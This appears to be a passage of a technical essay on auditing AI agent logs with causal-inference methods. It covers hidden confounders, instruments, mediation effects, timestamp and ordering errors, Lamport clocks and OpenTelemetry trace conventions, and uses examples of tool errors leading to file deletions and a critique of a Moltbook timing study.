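| Bin width | Everything recorded | One hidden common cause | Hidden cause that a recorded type affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

For an agent with an average delay of ten minutes, 80,000 one-minute bins would cover about 1,333 hours. The agent in the first example would make about 27 deletions in that time, which is very few for estimating covariances.

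The test also needs a threshold for deciding when a rank is low enough. With 30,000 bins, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.20 improved F1 from 0.47 to 0.80 for the graph with a hidden common cause, but reduced it from 0.88 to 0.62 for the fully recorded graph. An auditor who doesn't know whether a hidden process exists has no obvious way to choose the threshold.

Jin and Huang also used alarms from a real cellular network. They took five alarm types from one device and removed one known to affect two of the others. Their method found the missing alarm and scored an F1 of 0.76, while the best of six other methods scored 0.49. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the other Hawkes methods cannot represent a hidden process unless it is specified in advance. When they merged data from all 55 devices and 18 alarm types, the F1 fell to 0.17. They attribute the drop to differences between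 devices, which violate the assumption that one process generated all the data. Pooling agent runs from many workspaces could cause the same problem.

### Instruments, outages and staged rollouts

An auditor can sometimes estimate the effect of errors on deletions without identifying the hidden cause they share. This requires an instrument, which is a variable that changes how often errors happen, shares no hidden cause with deletions, and affects deletions only through errors.

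Suppose a supplier takes file servers down for maintenance on dates unrelated to the agent's work. In the wake-up example, say that errors rise from 0.6 to 1.6 per hour during maintenance while deletions stay at 0.3. The estimated effect of an error is the change in deletions divided by the change in errors:

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.3}{1.6 - 0.6} = 0$$

If each error caused 0.3 deletions, the deletion rate would double to 0.6 per hour. Over 100 hours of maintenance, the auditor would see about 60 deletions instead of 30, which is much more than chance would explain. If maintenance were a weak instrument, raising errors by only 0.05 per hour, the expected difference over 100 hours would be 1.5 deletions, too few to distinguish from chance.

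The third requirement is the hardest to defend. During maintenance, the server might also return empty folder listings, which could lead an agent to delete files it believes are abandoned. Deletions would then rise for a reason other than the errors. A scheduler outage would be worse because it would stop the wake-ups. Errors and deletions would both fall to zero, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that errors cause deletions.

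A staged rollout provides a comparison group. Suppose a company installs a repaired delete tool in some workspaces in March and in the rest in April. In February, both groups have 0.30 deletions per hour. In March, the rate falls to 0.24 in the repaired workspaces and 0.25 in the others. The repair accounts for about 0.01 of the drop, and something that affected both groups, such as an unrecorded model update, accounts for the other 0.05. An analyst who compared only February with March in the repaired workspaces would have attributed the full 0.06 to the repair.

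This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the repair. If the company started with the workspaces that had just lost the most files, deletions there might have fallen anyway. Choosing the order at random avoids this problem and makes the rollout an experiment, which a later section covers.

### Data from several regimes

If the same arrow appears at five companies, it is tempting to trust it more. But a hidden cause can be equally stable, as Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, point out. Their method, GRACE, looks for changes instead. It works on series measured at regular steps, so an auditor would have to convert events into counts. In the linear case, the apparent effect of errors on deletions in environment k is

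$$a_k = w + \Gamma + \Delta_k$$

where w is the true effect, Γ is the contribution of hidden causes and $\Delta_k$ is a change specific to that environment. Suppose the apparent effect is 0.3 at four companies and 0.1 at the fifth. The four equal values cannot separate w from Γ. The fifth suggests that somebody there changed the way errors lead to deletions, for example by limiting retries. If hidden causes contribute the same amount everywhere, and if changes only strengthen or weaken effects that already exist, w cannot be zero.

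Analysts can use GRACE without knowing which environments changed. Its guarantee requires a sufficiently large change in at least one environment but in fewer than half. In a simulation with five environments and a true effect of 0.5, the researchers reduced the effect to 0.05 in some of them. GRACE's estimate of the shared effect was 0.49 with one changed environment and 0.36 with two. It was 0.07 with three, because the changed environments were then the majority.

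GRACE recovered small simulated graphs perfectly. On a standard chemical-plant benchmark with a hidden common cause, its AUC was 0.81, but the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.44. Accuracy also fell sharply in simulations where recorded series strongly affected the hidden one. Agents could easily create that situation, since their retries add to server load, which causes more failures.

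A model update would be a poor source of variation for this method. It can change many behaviors at once, including how the agent responds to hidden causes, so the assumption that Γ stays the same would probably fail. A change to a single tool at one company is much closer to what the method requires.

### Human operators on Moltbook

Moltbook shows how hard it is to infer a hidden cause from timing alone. Its agents attracted wide attention in early 2026 for posts about their own consciousness, a religion and the end of humanity. Observers wanted to know whether people had prompted these posts, but the public record does not include that information.

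Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to answer this from posting times. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a framework that wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook. Li reasoned that scheduled agents would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would make the intervals irregular. For the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, about 18% of all authors, he calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. He classed the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced.

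The second threshold is the main problem. If a program posts at random moments at a constant rate, regardless of when it last posted, its intervals have a coefficient of exactly 1 in the long run. Any variation in its rate raises the coefficient. The median author had a coefficient of 1.08, close to what such a program would produce.

Even a regular schedule can produce irregular posts, because OpenClaw agents decide at each wake-up whether to post. If an agent posts with independent probability $p$ at each wake-up, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is $\sqrt{1-p}$. This exceeds 0.5 if the agent posts at fewer than three quarters of its wake-ups. If an agent makes three posts a minute apart every four hours, its intervals are 1, 1 and 238 minutes, and the coefficient is about 1.4. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced.

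Irregular timing was also common among accounts that were almost certainly automated. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents, but with median intervals below four minutes, which strongly suggests automation. Its figures include comments as well as posts, so they are not directly comparable with Li's.

Li had no sample of posts known to be human-prompted, so he checked the timing labels against signs of human involvement in the content, such as promotional language, and against the account owners' profiles. Neither association was significant (P = 0.20 and P = 0.42), and both were very weak, at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li interprets this as a sign that the three measures capture different aspects of human influence, which is possible, especially since the content measure was crude. But we would expect the same result if the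 timing label did not measure human influence at all.

Li's main evidence comes from a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach and reset every agent's login credentials. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. He concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

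This comparison is partly circular. Li removed only intervals shorter than one second, so the shutdown counts as a long interval for any agent that posted both before and after it. For example, an agent with 39 four-hour intervals and one 44-hour gap from the shutdown has a coefficient of about 1.25, so it counts as human-influenced. Agents that returned quickly are especially likely to have posted on both sides of the gap. The reset also affected every agent, so a quick return shows that an owner was paying attention, not that the owner dictated the posts.

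Li's dates also conflict with the stated 44-hour shutdown. They run from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours, whereas a restart on 2 February would match the 44 hours. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) reports 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the platform was still offline according to Li's dates. If the platform did restart that day, Li's six-hour window began a day late.

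Li also reports that 9.2% of authors looked autonomous between 30 January and 2 February, compared with 47.9% just after the restart. He attributes the increase to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did, which is the opposite of his other conclusion. The shutdown may be a simpler explanation, since it would lengthen intervals in the first period but not in the second.

Li's most widely noticed finding was that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li examined six themes and could classify the timing of four originators. Since only 15.3% of classifiable authors counted as autonomous, four authors chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). He also notes that the themes became rarer after the restart, when operators had to reconnect their agents. But references to "my human" fell almost fourfold, the second-largest drop,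 and Li attributes that phrase to the platform's suggestions, not to operators.

None of this shows that the agents acted alone. Moltbook's security was so poor that people could post as any agent, and they may well have written some of the viral posts. Regular timing is reasonable evidence that a schedule triggered the posts, although a person could still have written the instructions. Irregular timing is weak evidence either way, so the 54.8% is not a usable estimate of human influence. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that people steered 15–20% of active posters to some degree, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. Price and colleagues conclude that public traces alone cannot establish how much of the activity was prompted and how much was autonomous, which seems right to us.

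### Influence or similarity

Another question is whether agents on Moltbook influence each other. If one agent posts about consciousness and another that often comments on its posts soon does the same, the idea may have spread from the first to the second. But the two agents may have similar instructions, which could explain both the shared topic and the frequent comments.

The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that data on who is connected to whom and who did what generally cannot separate these explanations if unrecorded traits affect both connections and behavior. Suppose half of all agents have instructions to discuss philosophy. These agents post about consciousness four times a day, and the others do so once a day. Agents comment only on posts by agents of the same kind, and no agent influences another. The average agent posts about consciousness 2.5 times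 a day. But the philosophical agents write four fifths of these posts, so after seeing one, we should expect each of its author's contacts to post about consciousness 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 times a day on average.

A connection between two agents is a collider because the traits of both affect whether it forms. Restricting the analysis to connected agents therefore creates an association between their traits, even if the traits are unrelated in the whole population. Recording the relevant traits helps correct this bias, but adding more posts to the dataset does not.

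Studies of agents have an advantage over studies of people because logs can record both an agent's instructions and every post it read. If the second agent never loaded the first agent's post, that post did not influence it directly. If it did load the post, the auditor still needs to know whether it would have written about consciousness without reading the post.

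## Direct effects and effects through intermediate events

If an auditor has ruled out hidden common causes and still finds an arrow from errors to deletions, the arrow represents a direct effect, one that passes through no other recorded event type. Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on what the company logs.

In the running example, errors (E) lead to deletions (D) only through retries (R), so an arrow from E to D appears only if the company does not log retries. If the company logged every file the agent opened, the arrow from R to D might split into smaller steps.

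Aalen, Røysland and colleagues (2012) write in *Causality, mediation and time* that, in a sense, "direct effects do not really exist." In their medical example, an osteoporosis drug reduces back pain by preventing fractures, and possibly also by acting on the nervous system. The second effect looks direct only because nobody has recorded the biochemical steps in between.

An unrecorded intermediate event does less damage than a hidden common cause. Jin and Huang, whose rank test searches for hidden common causes, usually leave unrecorded intermediates out of the graph because their method generally cannot identify them and the arrow from the recorded cause can include their effect. Once the method has found the recorded causes of an event type, though, it can determine how many hidden intermediates lie between them and that event type. An auditor without a record of retries will still correctly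 predict that preventing errors prevents deletions, but that prediction will be wrong if the missing events are the wake-ups that triggered both in an earlier example.

### Total effects in a Hawkes model

The total effect of an error includes every route from it to a deletion. In a Hawkes model, we can calculate it by adding up chains of triggered events. With A for the influence matrix, the entry for E and D is 0, so one error triggers no deletions directly. The chain error, retry, deletion contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 deletions per error. With a second retry in the chain, it contributes 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, and with a third 0.009. The powers of A contain these numbers, since A² covers all chains of two steps, A³ all chains of three, and so on. Their sum is

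$$T = I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1}$$

The second equality holds because multiplying the sum of the first n + 1 terms by I − A gives $I - A^{n+1}$, and $A^{n+1}$ shrinks to zero as n grows if the chains die out. For the coding agent, T is as follows.

| Event type | Expected number after one E | Expected number after one R | Expected number after one D |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
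| R | 0.714 | 1.429 | 0 |
| D | 0.143 | 0.286 | 1 |

The diagonal includes the original event, so one retry leads to 0.429 further retries. One error leads to 0.5 × (1/0.7) × 0.2, or about 0.143 deletions, although errors have no direct effect on deletions.

Mogensen, Aalen and Strohmaier (2023), in *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis*, use the same matrix to divide a total effect into a direct part and a part that passes through a mediator. They call a Hawkes process causal if an injected event leads to the same distribution of later events as one that occurs on its own, which is a version of the earlier invariance condition. In an example with one unrecorded process, they prove that the covariances of the recorded events determine both parts of the effect.

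If an engineer removes all tool errors, retries fall from 1 per hour to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. Deletions fall from 0.21 per hour to 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.286, or about 0.067. In 1,000 hours, that is 67 deletions instead of 210. An auditor who took the missing arrow from E to D to mean that errors are harmless would miss that removing them prevents about two thirds of the deletions. Blocking all retries would leave only 10 deletions, but it would also block the retries that would have finished the task.

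Aalen and colleagues give a real example. Highly educated women have a higher risk of breast cancer, but a study they cite found that education acts only through other factors, such as having children later. A graph that included those factors would have no arrow from education to cancer.

Looking only a short time ahead can hide an indirect effect too. Eichler and Didelez build up longer-term effects recursively from the one-step coefficients. In the coding agent's model, where every kernel has an average delay of ten minutes, one error raises the intensity of deletions u hours later by

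$$2\left(e^{-4.2u} - e^{-6u}\right)$$

An error's effect on the deletion rate is zero at the moment of the error and highest about 12 minutes later. One error adds about 0.0005 deletions in the first minute, 0.03 in the first ten minutes and 0.14 in the first hour, so an auditor who compared one-minute windows would find almost no effect.

Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. *Identification and estimation of mediational effects of longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2024) calls this "inconsistent mediation" and raises the possibility that it occurs in ventilated COVID-19 patients, with kidney injury as the mediator. Similarly, a tool error might make an agent more careful while the retries it triggers cause damage. The total effect could then be small even if the direct and indirect effects were both large.

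### Comparing runs with the same retries

An auditor might test whether errors have a direct effect by comparing runs with and without an error, separately for runs that contain a retry and runs that do not. This comparison can suggest a direct effect where none exists.

In an invented example, a log covers 4,000 tasks, half of them hard, but does not record difficulty. The first command fails with an error in half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones. An error raises the agent's retry rate from 10% to 50% in easy tasks and from 50% to 90% in hard ones. A retry doubles the chance of a deletion, from 1% to 2% in an easy task and from 5% to 10% in a hard one, and errors affect deletions only through retries.

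| | Deletions in runs with a retry | Deletions in runs without a retry | Deletions in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 52 of 600 (8.7%) | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 86 of 2,000 (4.3%) |
| Error | 100 of 1,400 (7.1%) | 10 of 600 (1.7%) | 110 of 2,000 (5.5%) |

Errors seem to prevent deletions both in runs with a retry and in runs without one. But across all runs, errors increase deletions by 1.2 percentage points, which is their true total effect.

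The false direct effect comes from the trail E → R ← difficulty → D. R is a collider, so sorting the runs by retries opens this trail, as in the earlier example of unrecorded urgency. Of the 600 runs with a retry but no error, 500 (83%) are hard tasks. The share is lower among the 1,400 runs with both, at 900 (64%), because an error often leads to a retry even in an easy task. If the log recorded difficulty, the auditor would see that hard tasks with a retry lead to a deletion 10% of the time, with or without an error.

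Leaving retries out gives the right total effect here only because errors were equally common in easy and hard tasks. If hard tasks also caused more errors, difficulty would confound that comparison as well.

The home visits Didelez describes have the same structure, with hospital stays in place of retries and unmeasured health in place of difficulty. Nurses' availability alone determines the visits, so an analyst can estimate the visits' total effect on survival without data on health, by comparing visiting schedules and ignoring hospital stays. Didelez cites proofs by the statistician James Robins that causal conclusions are possible in such a situation, at least for discrete times. It is harder to tell whether visits also affect survival other than through hospital stays. Didelez warns that the standard approach, modeling the death rate using both past visits and past hospital stays, will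 typically mislead.

Most methods for estimating a dependence graph test each arrow while controlling for all the other recorded event types. An estimated arrow from errors to deletions may therefore come from controlling for retries.

### Controlled and natural direct effects

So far "direct" has referred to an entry in a matrix or an arrow in a graph. For models in which effects do not simply add up, statisticians define direct effects by what would happen after certain interventions. Let Y(e, r) be the number of deletions in a run if someone sets the error to e (1 for an error, 0 for none) and the times of all retries to r. The controlled direct effect is

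$$\text{CDE}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1, r) - Y(0, r)\big]$$

The controlled direct effect of an error on deletions compares runs with and without the error when both have the same fixed retries, for example none at all. Estimating it requires that it be possible to set the retries, and that the log record both the common causes of errors and deletions and the common causes of retries and deletions. The last requirement fails if difficulty affects both retries and deletions but isn't logged. The log must also contain enough runs with errors and enough without them for the retry pattern in question.

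Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, treat the cause and the mediator as two treatments given one after the other. Their approach works even if the error itself changes a common cause of retries and deletions. Let v be the recorded condition of the workspace after the first command. If nothing else confounds the comparison, then

$$P(y \text{ after setting } e, r) = \sum_v P(y \mid e, r, v)\,P(v \mid e)$$

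The formula weights each condition v by how often it follows e, whether or not the agent then retries. Sorting runs by their retries would instead weight v by how often it occurs among runs with retries, which caused the bias in the table.

The controlled direct effect can depend on the chosen r. In an earlier example, a retry triggered 0.4 deletions if it followed an error and none otherwise, so the controlled direct effect of an error is 0 with no retries and 0.4 with one. Didelez and colleagues therefore advise against calculating an indirect effect by subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect. They also define a standardized direct effect, in which the number of retries is drawn from the same distribution whether or not an error occurs. If half of all runs get one retry and the rest get none, this effect is 0.2.

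The natural direct effect instead gives each run the retries it would have made without the error, written R(0):

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1, R(0)) - Y(0, R(0))\big]$$

The natural indirect effect is the rest of the total effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1, R(1)) - Y(1, R(0))]$. Dividing the effect this way is useful for questions such as how much of the damage from errors comes from the extra retries they cause. Suppose the agent retries once in 20% of runs without an error and in 70% of runs with one. The total effect is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 deletions per error. The natural direct effect is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the other 0.20 comes from additional retries.

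The figure of 0.08 assumes that the runs that would have retried even without an error are typical, so that a retry after an error triggers 0.4 deletions in them too. If those runs were in badly set-up workspaces, the true number might be 0.8, and the natural direct effect would be 0.16. The log cannot confirm the assumption because, for each run, it shows how the agent behaved either without an error or after one, but not both. Statisticians call it a cross-world assumption because it links what a run would do in two situations that cannot both occur.

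Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe a case where the controlled direct effect can be calculated but the natural direct effect cannot. In a trial, a drug for river blindness is assigned at random, and a clinic treats harmful reactions to it. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug and have no clinic. Data from both groups are enough to calculate the controlled effect, which is the effect of having a clinic when everyone takes the drug or when nobody does. The natural effect depends on what would happen if people had a clinic but took the drug only if they would have chosen it outside the trial. This can't be calculated because people inclined to choose the drug are also more inclined to use a clinic, and nobody in the data faced both choices. AI agents partly avoid this problem because engineers can restart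 an agent from the same recorded state with and without an error.

Natural effects are also hard to estimate if the error changes something that affects both retries and deletions, such as a half-written file. *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder* addresses this problem in a trial that encouraged people to change several habits at once. When body weight was the mediator, the treatment had also changed other habits that affected both weight and the outcome. The proposed solution depends on a number that analysts have to assume, so they try several values and see how much the estimate changes.

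### Mediators that unfold over time

Some statisticians doubt that natural effects are meaningful when the mediator is a process. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (Aalen, Stensrud and colleagues, 2020, not the later paper of the same title by Mogensen and colleagues) considers a patient who would survive to a given date with one treatment but not with the other. The mediator then has no value at that date under the second treatment. Agent runs can have the same problem. An error might make an agent end its run after five minutes to ask its user, while without the error it would have retried another command in minute 20. The natural direct effect would require that retry to happen in the run that had already ended.

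Aalen and his coauthors had raised a more basic objection in 2012. HIV drugs reduce the amount of virus in the body and seem to have other benefits. Defining their natural direct effect requires giving a patient the drugs while keeping the virus at its untreated level, which nobody can do. Researchers rely instead on circumstantial evidence, such as patients whose immune systems improve even though the amount of virus does not fall. For such cases, the 2012 paper proposes defining a direct effect as the part of the flow through a dynamic system that bypasses the mediator. The entries of the influence matrix fit this definition well.

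Others still use effects of this kind. In *Mediation analysis of time-to-event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators*, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2019) present a method that allows for common causes that change over time and does not require effects to add up. According to Mogensen and colleagues, the method assigns a patient who dies the mediator value they would have had if the death had been prevented, and it needs an untestable cross-world assumption.

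Didelez proposed an alternative in 2019, building on work by Robins and Richardson. It leaves the mediator alone and imagines splitting the cause into two components that someone could change separately. One acts only through the mediator and the other only outside it. A statin, for example, might lower the risk of heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol and partly by reducing inflammation. In ordinary data the two components always occur together, so their separate effects can be calculated only under certain assumptions. Translated to the coding agent, these are:

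- Chance, or something in the log, determines when errors occur.
- Given the history of the run, the next retry depends only on the first component.
- Given the history of the run, the next deletion depends only on the second.

Hidden difficulty would also violate these assumptions. Their advantage is that an experiment could test them if someone found a way to apply one component without the other. Robins and colleagues value this testability because it follows the rule "no causation without manipulation". The 2012 paper by Aalen and colleagues quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who rejects that rule.

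The practical difference is smaller than the dispute suggests. Strohmaier and colleagues (2015) show in *Dynamic path analysis* that in linear models an indirect effect is a product of coefficients along a path, which doesn't require combining two scenarios for one person. The coding agent's Hawkes model is linear in this sense, so all these definitions give a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.143. The definitions give different values when the effect of a retry depends on whether an error came before it.

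Definitions of these effects have also begun to merge. Hızlı, John and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Causal Mediation through a Point Process*, studied how stomach surgery changes blood sugar through the timing and size of meals, which are events that occur at irregular times. They call their effects natural but define them by splitting the surgery into two components. They acknowledge that no statistical test can check their assumptions.

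An auditor who borrows a method should check what it counts as direct. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) analyzes prompts to exercise, and the only mediator it considers for each prompt is the number of walking steps in the next 30 minutes. An effect that runs through later steps but not through those first ones counts as direct. Suppose an auditor used this method with the first retry after an error as the mediator. If the error also triggered a second retry, and not through the first, any damage from the second would count as a direct effect of the error.

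For audits, splitting the cause seems more useful to us than using natural effects, because the auditor has to name two parts that an engineer could change separately.

### The error message and the state it leaves behind

A tool error has two such components, either of which can lead to a deletion. The agent reads a message that the command failed, and the failure leaves the environment in a different state than success would have.

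Suppose an agent issues a command to move into the temporary folder, then a command to delete everything in the current folder. If the move fails, the second command deletes the wrong files. This can happen even if the agent never reads the error message or changes its plan, because the same delete command affects different files when run in a different folder. The error message can also lead to harm when the agent is in the right folder, for example by prompting it to look for a lock file to remove.

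The table gives invented numbers of deletions outside the task per 1,000 runs.

| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is in the right folder | 10 | 40 |
| Agent is in the wrong folder | 300 | 90 |

The total effect of an error is the difference between an ordinary error (bottom right) and an ordinary success (top left), which is 80 deletions per 1,000 runs. In the right folder, the failure message adds 30 deletions. In the wrong folder, it prevents 210, because it prompts the agent to check where it is. We can divide the total into 30 from the message and 50 from the folder, or into 290 from the folder and −210 from the message. Robins and colleagues give both kinds of division in their general theory, and neither is more correct. If a team saw retries follow error messages and decided to hide the messages, deletions would rise from 90 to 300. They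 would fall to 40 if the team kept the messages but made sure that a failed move could not leave the agent in the wrong folder.

The two components mix if the agent lists the files in the wrong folder, because what it reads then depends on the state of the environment. Comparing the table's rows therefore captures both what the delete command does in each folder and how the agent reacts to what it finds there. Separating these effects would also require controlling what later commands return.

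If a log contains only the top-left and bottom-right cases, an auditor cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of the folder, however many runs the log contains. Some logs also contain the other two cases. A command may time out after it has done its work, so the agent reads about a failure that did not happen, or a script may report success although one of its steps failed. Because the tool's report is wrong in these runs, the auditor needs a record of the environment to find them, such as the current folder after each command. These runs are also unlikely to be typical. For instance, heavy load causes timeouts and may affect deletions in other ways.

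## Errors introduced by timestamps, missing records and selection

A log entry can be false, as when a script reports success after a failed step. More often the entries describe real events, but some have the wrong time, some are missing, or the company has kept records of only certain runs. Any of these faults can add, remove or reverse an arrow in a dependence graph.

### Events that share a timestamp

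The definition of local independence assumes that no two events happen at the same time. Didelez gives the example of a couple who die in the same car accident. Neither death comes before the other, and the accident caused both.

Parallel tool calls have the same structure. A model can request a search and a delete command in one response, and the software then starts both within milliseconds. If the search fails and the command deletes the wrong file, the log may show an error followed by a deletion. But the model requested the deletion before it saw any error, so the error cannot have influenced that request, although the two tools may still interact through shared files. Treating each combination of simultaneous events as its own event type, as Didelez does, soon becomes unwieldy, since ten tools form 45 pairs. Logging each tool call with an identifier of the model response that requested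 it is easier. The auditor can then see which calls the model requested without knowing each other's results.

Coarse timestamps also give the same time to events that happened one after another. Suppose a fast agent hits an error, retries and deletes a file within a second, and the tool server rounds times to the nearest second while the agent's software drops the fraction of a second.

| Event | Actual time | Written by | Time in the log |
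|---|---|---|---|
| Error (E) | 10:15:07.55 | tool server | 10:15:08 |
| Retry (R) | 10:15:07.95 | agent | 10:15:07 |
| Deletion (D) | 10:15:08.45 | tool server | 10:15:08 |

In the log, the retry comes before the error that prompted it, and the error and the deletion are tied. If this happened often, a method that considers only strictly earlier events could draw an arrow from the retry to the error and would miss the one from the error to the retry. Rounding every timestamp by the same rule can make events tie but can't reverse their order. The reversal here comes from mixing two rounding rules, and clocks that disagree have the same effect. In the SAP log, a model call ended about four milliseconds before the tool call began. If two machines had recorded these events, a five-millisecond difference between their clocks would have been enough to reverse the order.

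Tied timestamps also make estimated effects too small. If each triggered retry comes 0.3 seconds after its error and the log keeps only whole seconds, the two events share a timestamp 70% of the time. In the earlier Hawkes model, one error triggers 0.5 retries on average. Fitting that model to the coarse log would give about 0.15, and most of the other retries would be counted in the base rate.

Batched writing can have a similar result. OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating the Collector Batch Processor* (2026) describes how the project's Collector, a program that passes records on to storage, combines and splits requests before forwarding them. If the storage system dates records by their arrival, a whole batch gets nearly the same time. The order of arrival doesn't reliably show which operation began first, because tracing software usually sends a record when an operation ends. The record of a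 tool call that ran for eight seconds will arrive after the record of a short call that began later but finished sooner.

To avoid these problems, the program that performs an operation should log when the operation starts and ends, to the millisecond or finer, and the arrival time should go in a separate field. Each program should also number its records consecutively, which preserves their order even when the clock is coarse.

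### Estimating arrows within a time bin

An auditor may have only an old log with coarse times. Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Hawkes Processes for Learning Causal Structure from Discrete-Time Event Sequences*, adapt the Hawkes model to this case by letting events in the same time bin influence one another. With $N_j^{(m)}$ for the number of type j events in bin m and Δ for the bin width, the intensity of type i in bin n is

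$$\lambda_i^{(n)} = \mu_i + \sum_j \sum_{m \le n} \varphi_{ij}\big((n-m)\Delta\big)\, N_j^{(m)}, \qquad \varphi_{ii}(0) = 0$$

The sum includes the current bin, m = n, which an ordinary Hawkes model leaves out. The condition on the right prevents the model from using a count to predict that same count. All kernels have the same exponential shape, so the algorithm estimates only their strengths. It starts with an empty graph and repeatedly makes the single change (adding, removing or reversing an arrow) that most improves the penalized likelihood. It excludes loops because there is no time order within a bin to distinguish one direction from the other.

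The direction has to come from the counts instead. Suppose the number of errors in a bin follows a Poisson distribution with mean a. Each error triggers a Poisson number of retries with mean α, and a Poisson number with mean b occurs for other reasons. Then

$$\text{mean}(R) = \alpha a + b, \qquad \text{variance}(R) = \alpha a + b + \alpha^2 a$$

With a = 2, α = 0.5 and b = 1, errors and retries both average 2 events per bin, but the variance is 2 for errors and 2.5 for retries. The errors are Poisson and the retries are not, since a Poisson count's variance equals its mean. If retries caused errors in the same way, the retries would be Poisson instead. Qiao and colleagues prove that no model of this form in which retries cause errors can fit the same distribution. For more than two event types, their theorem also requires faithfulness and a log that contains every common cause.

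The theorem depends on the assumption that one error can trigger several retries in the same bin. If each error triggers at most one, the retry counts are Poisson too, and a model in which each retry triggers at most one error fits the counts equally well. An agent will rarely retry twice within a second, so the theorem may offer little help with a log that has one-second bins. Errors that are more common by day than by night also violate the assumptions, because the variance of their counts exceeds the mean.

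In simulations, mostly with 20 event types, Qiao and colleagues' method was more accurate than four others at every bin width tried, but its accuracy fell as the bins widened. On eight months of alarms from 55 devices in a real cellular network, its F1 rose as the bins widened from one second to nine, while the other methods' scores fell. They attribute the rise to logging delays that made the one-second timestamps inaccurate. Precise but inaccurate timestamps can thus make results worse. Each machine should regularly log how far its clock is from a reference clock, so that an auditor can avoid bins narrower than the error.

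### Happened-before and parent identifiers

Order does not have to come from clocks. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), defined a relation that uses only the sequence of events within each program and the messages between programs. Event x happened before event y if

- both occur in the same program and x comes first,
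- x is the sending of a message and y is its receipt, or
- a chain of such steps leads from x to y.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, whatever the clocks show.

Lamport also described counters that respect this order. Each program raises its counter with every event and attaches the value to every message, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. In the table above, the server might number the error 3 and send the result to the agent. The agent would receive it as event 4 and retry as event 5, and the deletion would get a higher number. Sorting the events by number would then restore the true order. A lower number does not prove that one event happened before another, because agents that never communicate number their events independently. Vector clocks remove this ambiguity by having each program keep a counter for every program.

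The relation is mainly useful to an auditor for excluding causes. If the log covers every channel and shows no chain of messages from one agent's error to another agent's deletion, the error did not cause the deletion. Lamport's example of a missing channel is a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. Agents can also affect each other through a shared file, or through an employee who reads one agent's output and instructs another.

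Standard trace formats record part of this relation. Each operation's record contains its own identifier, its parent's identifier and the trace's identifier. In a common layout, the model call and the tool call are both children of the agent's run. The tool call's parent identifier then shows which run made the call but not which model response requested it, so the log needs a separate identifier to link the call to the response.

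Logs from connected machines are misleading if an analyst treats them as unrelated. In an example from *THP* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an alarm on one network device leads to two alarms on its neighbor. An analyst who considers each device separately wrongly concludes that one of the neighbor's alarms causes the other. The same could happen with two agents that hand work to each other, unless a shared trace identifier lets the auditor join their logs.

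These identifiers narrow the list of possible causes, and they work best when every tool call, message and shared file carries the identifier of the operation that produced it. But they don't prove that the earlier event made a difference. For example, an error message may enter the model's input before a retry, but if the agent repeats 30% of its commands after a failure and also 30% after a success, the error did not affect how often it retries.

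### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from there by 21 August. Companies are adopting the format anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began offering trace export for Claude agents in October, as a public beta. Mapping each new agent framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which also describes a trial in which AI agents do much of the mapping and engineers review it.

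Changing field names can distort a log. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a version from before the move, existing software should keep writing the older format unless a user opts in to the newer one, so one company's log can contain both. If an update in June renames the field an auditor uses to identify tool calls, the calls will seem to stop in June. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warns that dashboards can miss data in this way without reporting an error. Fngi recommends managing field names as a versioned contract, converting them to one standard on export and checking regularly that the expected data arrive.

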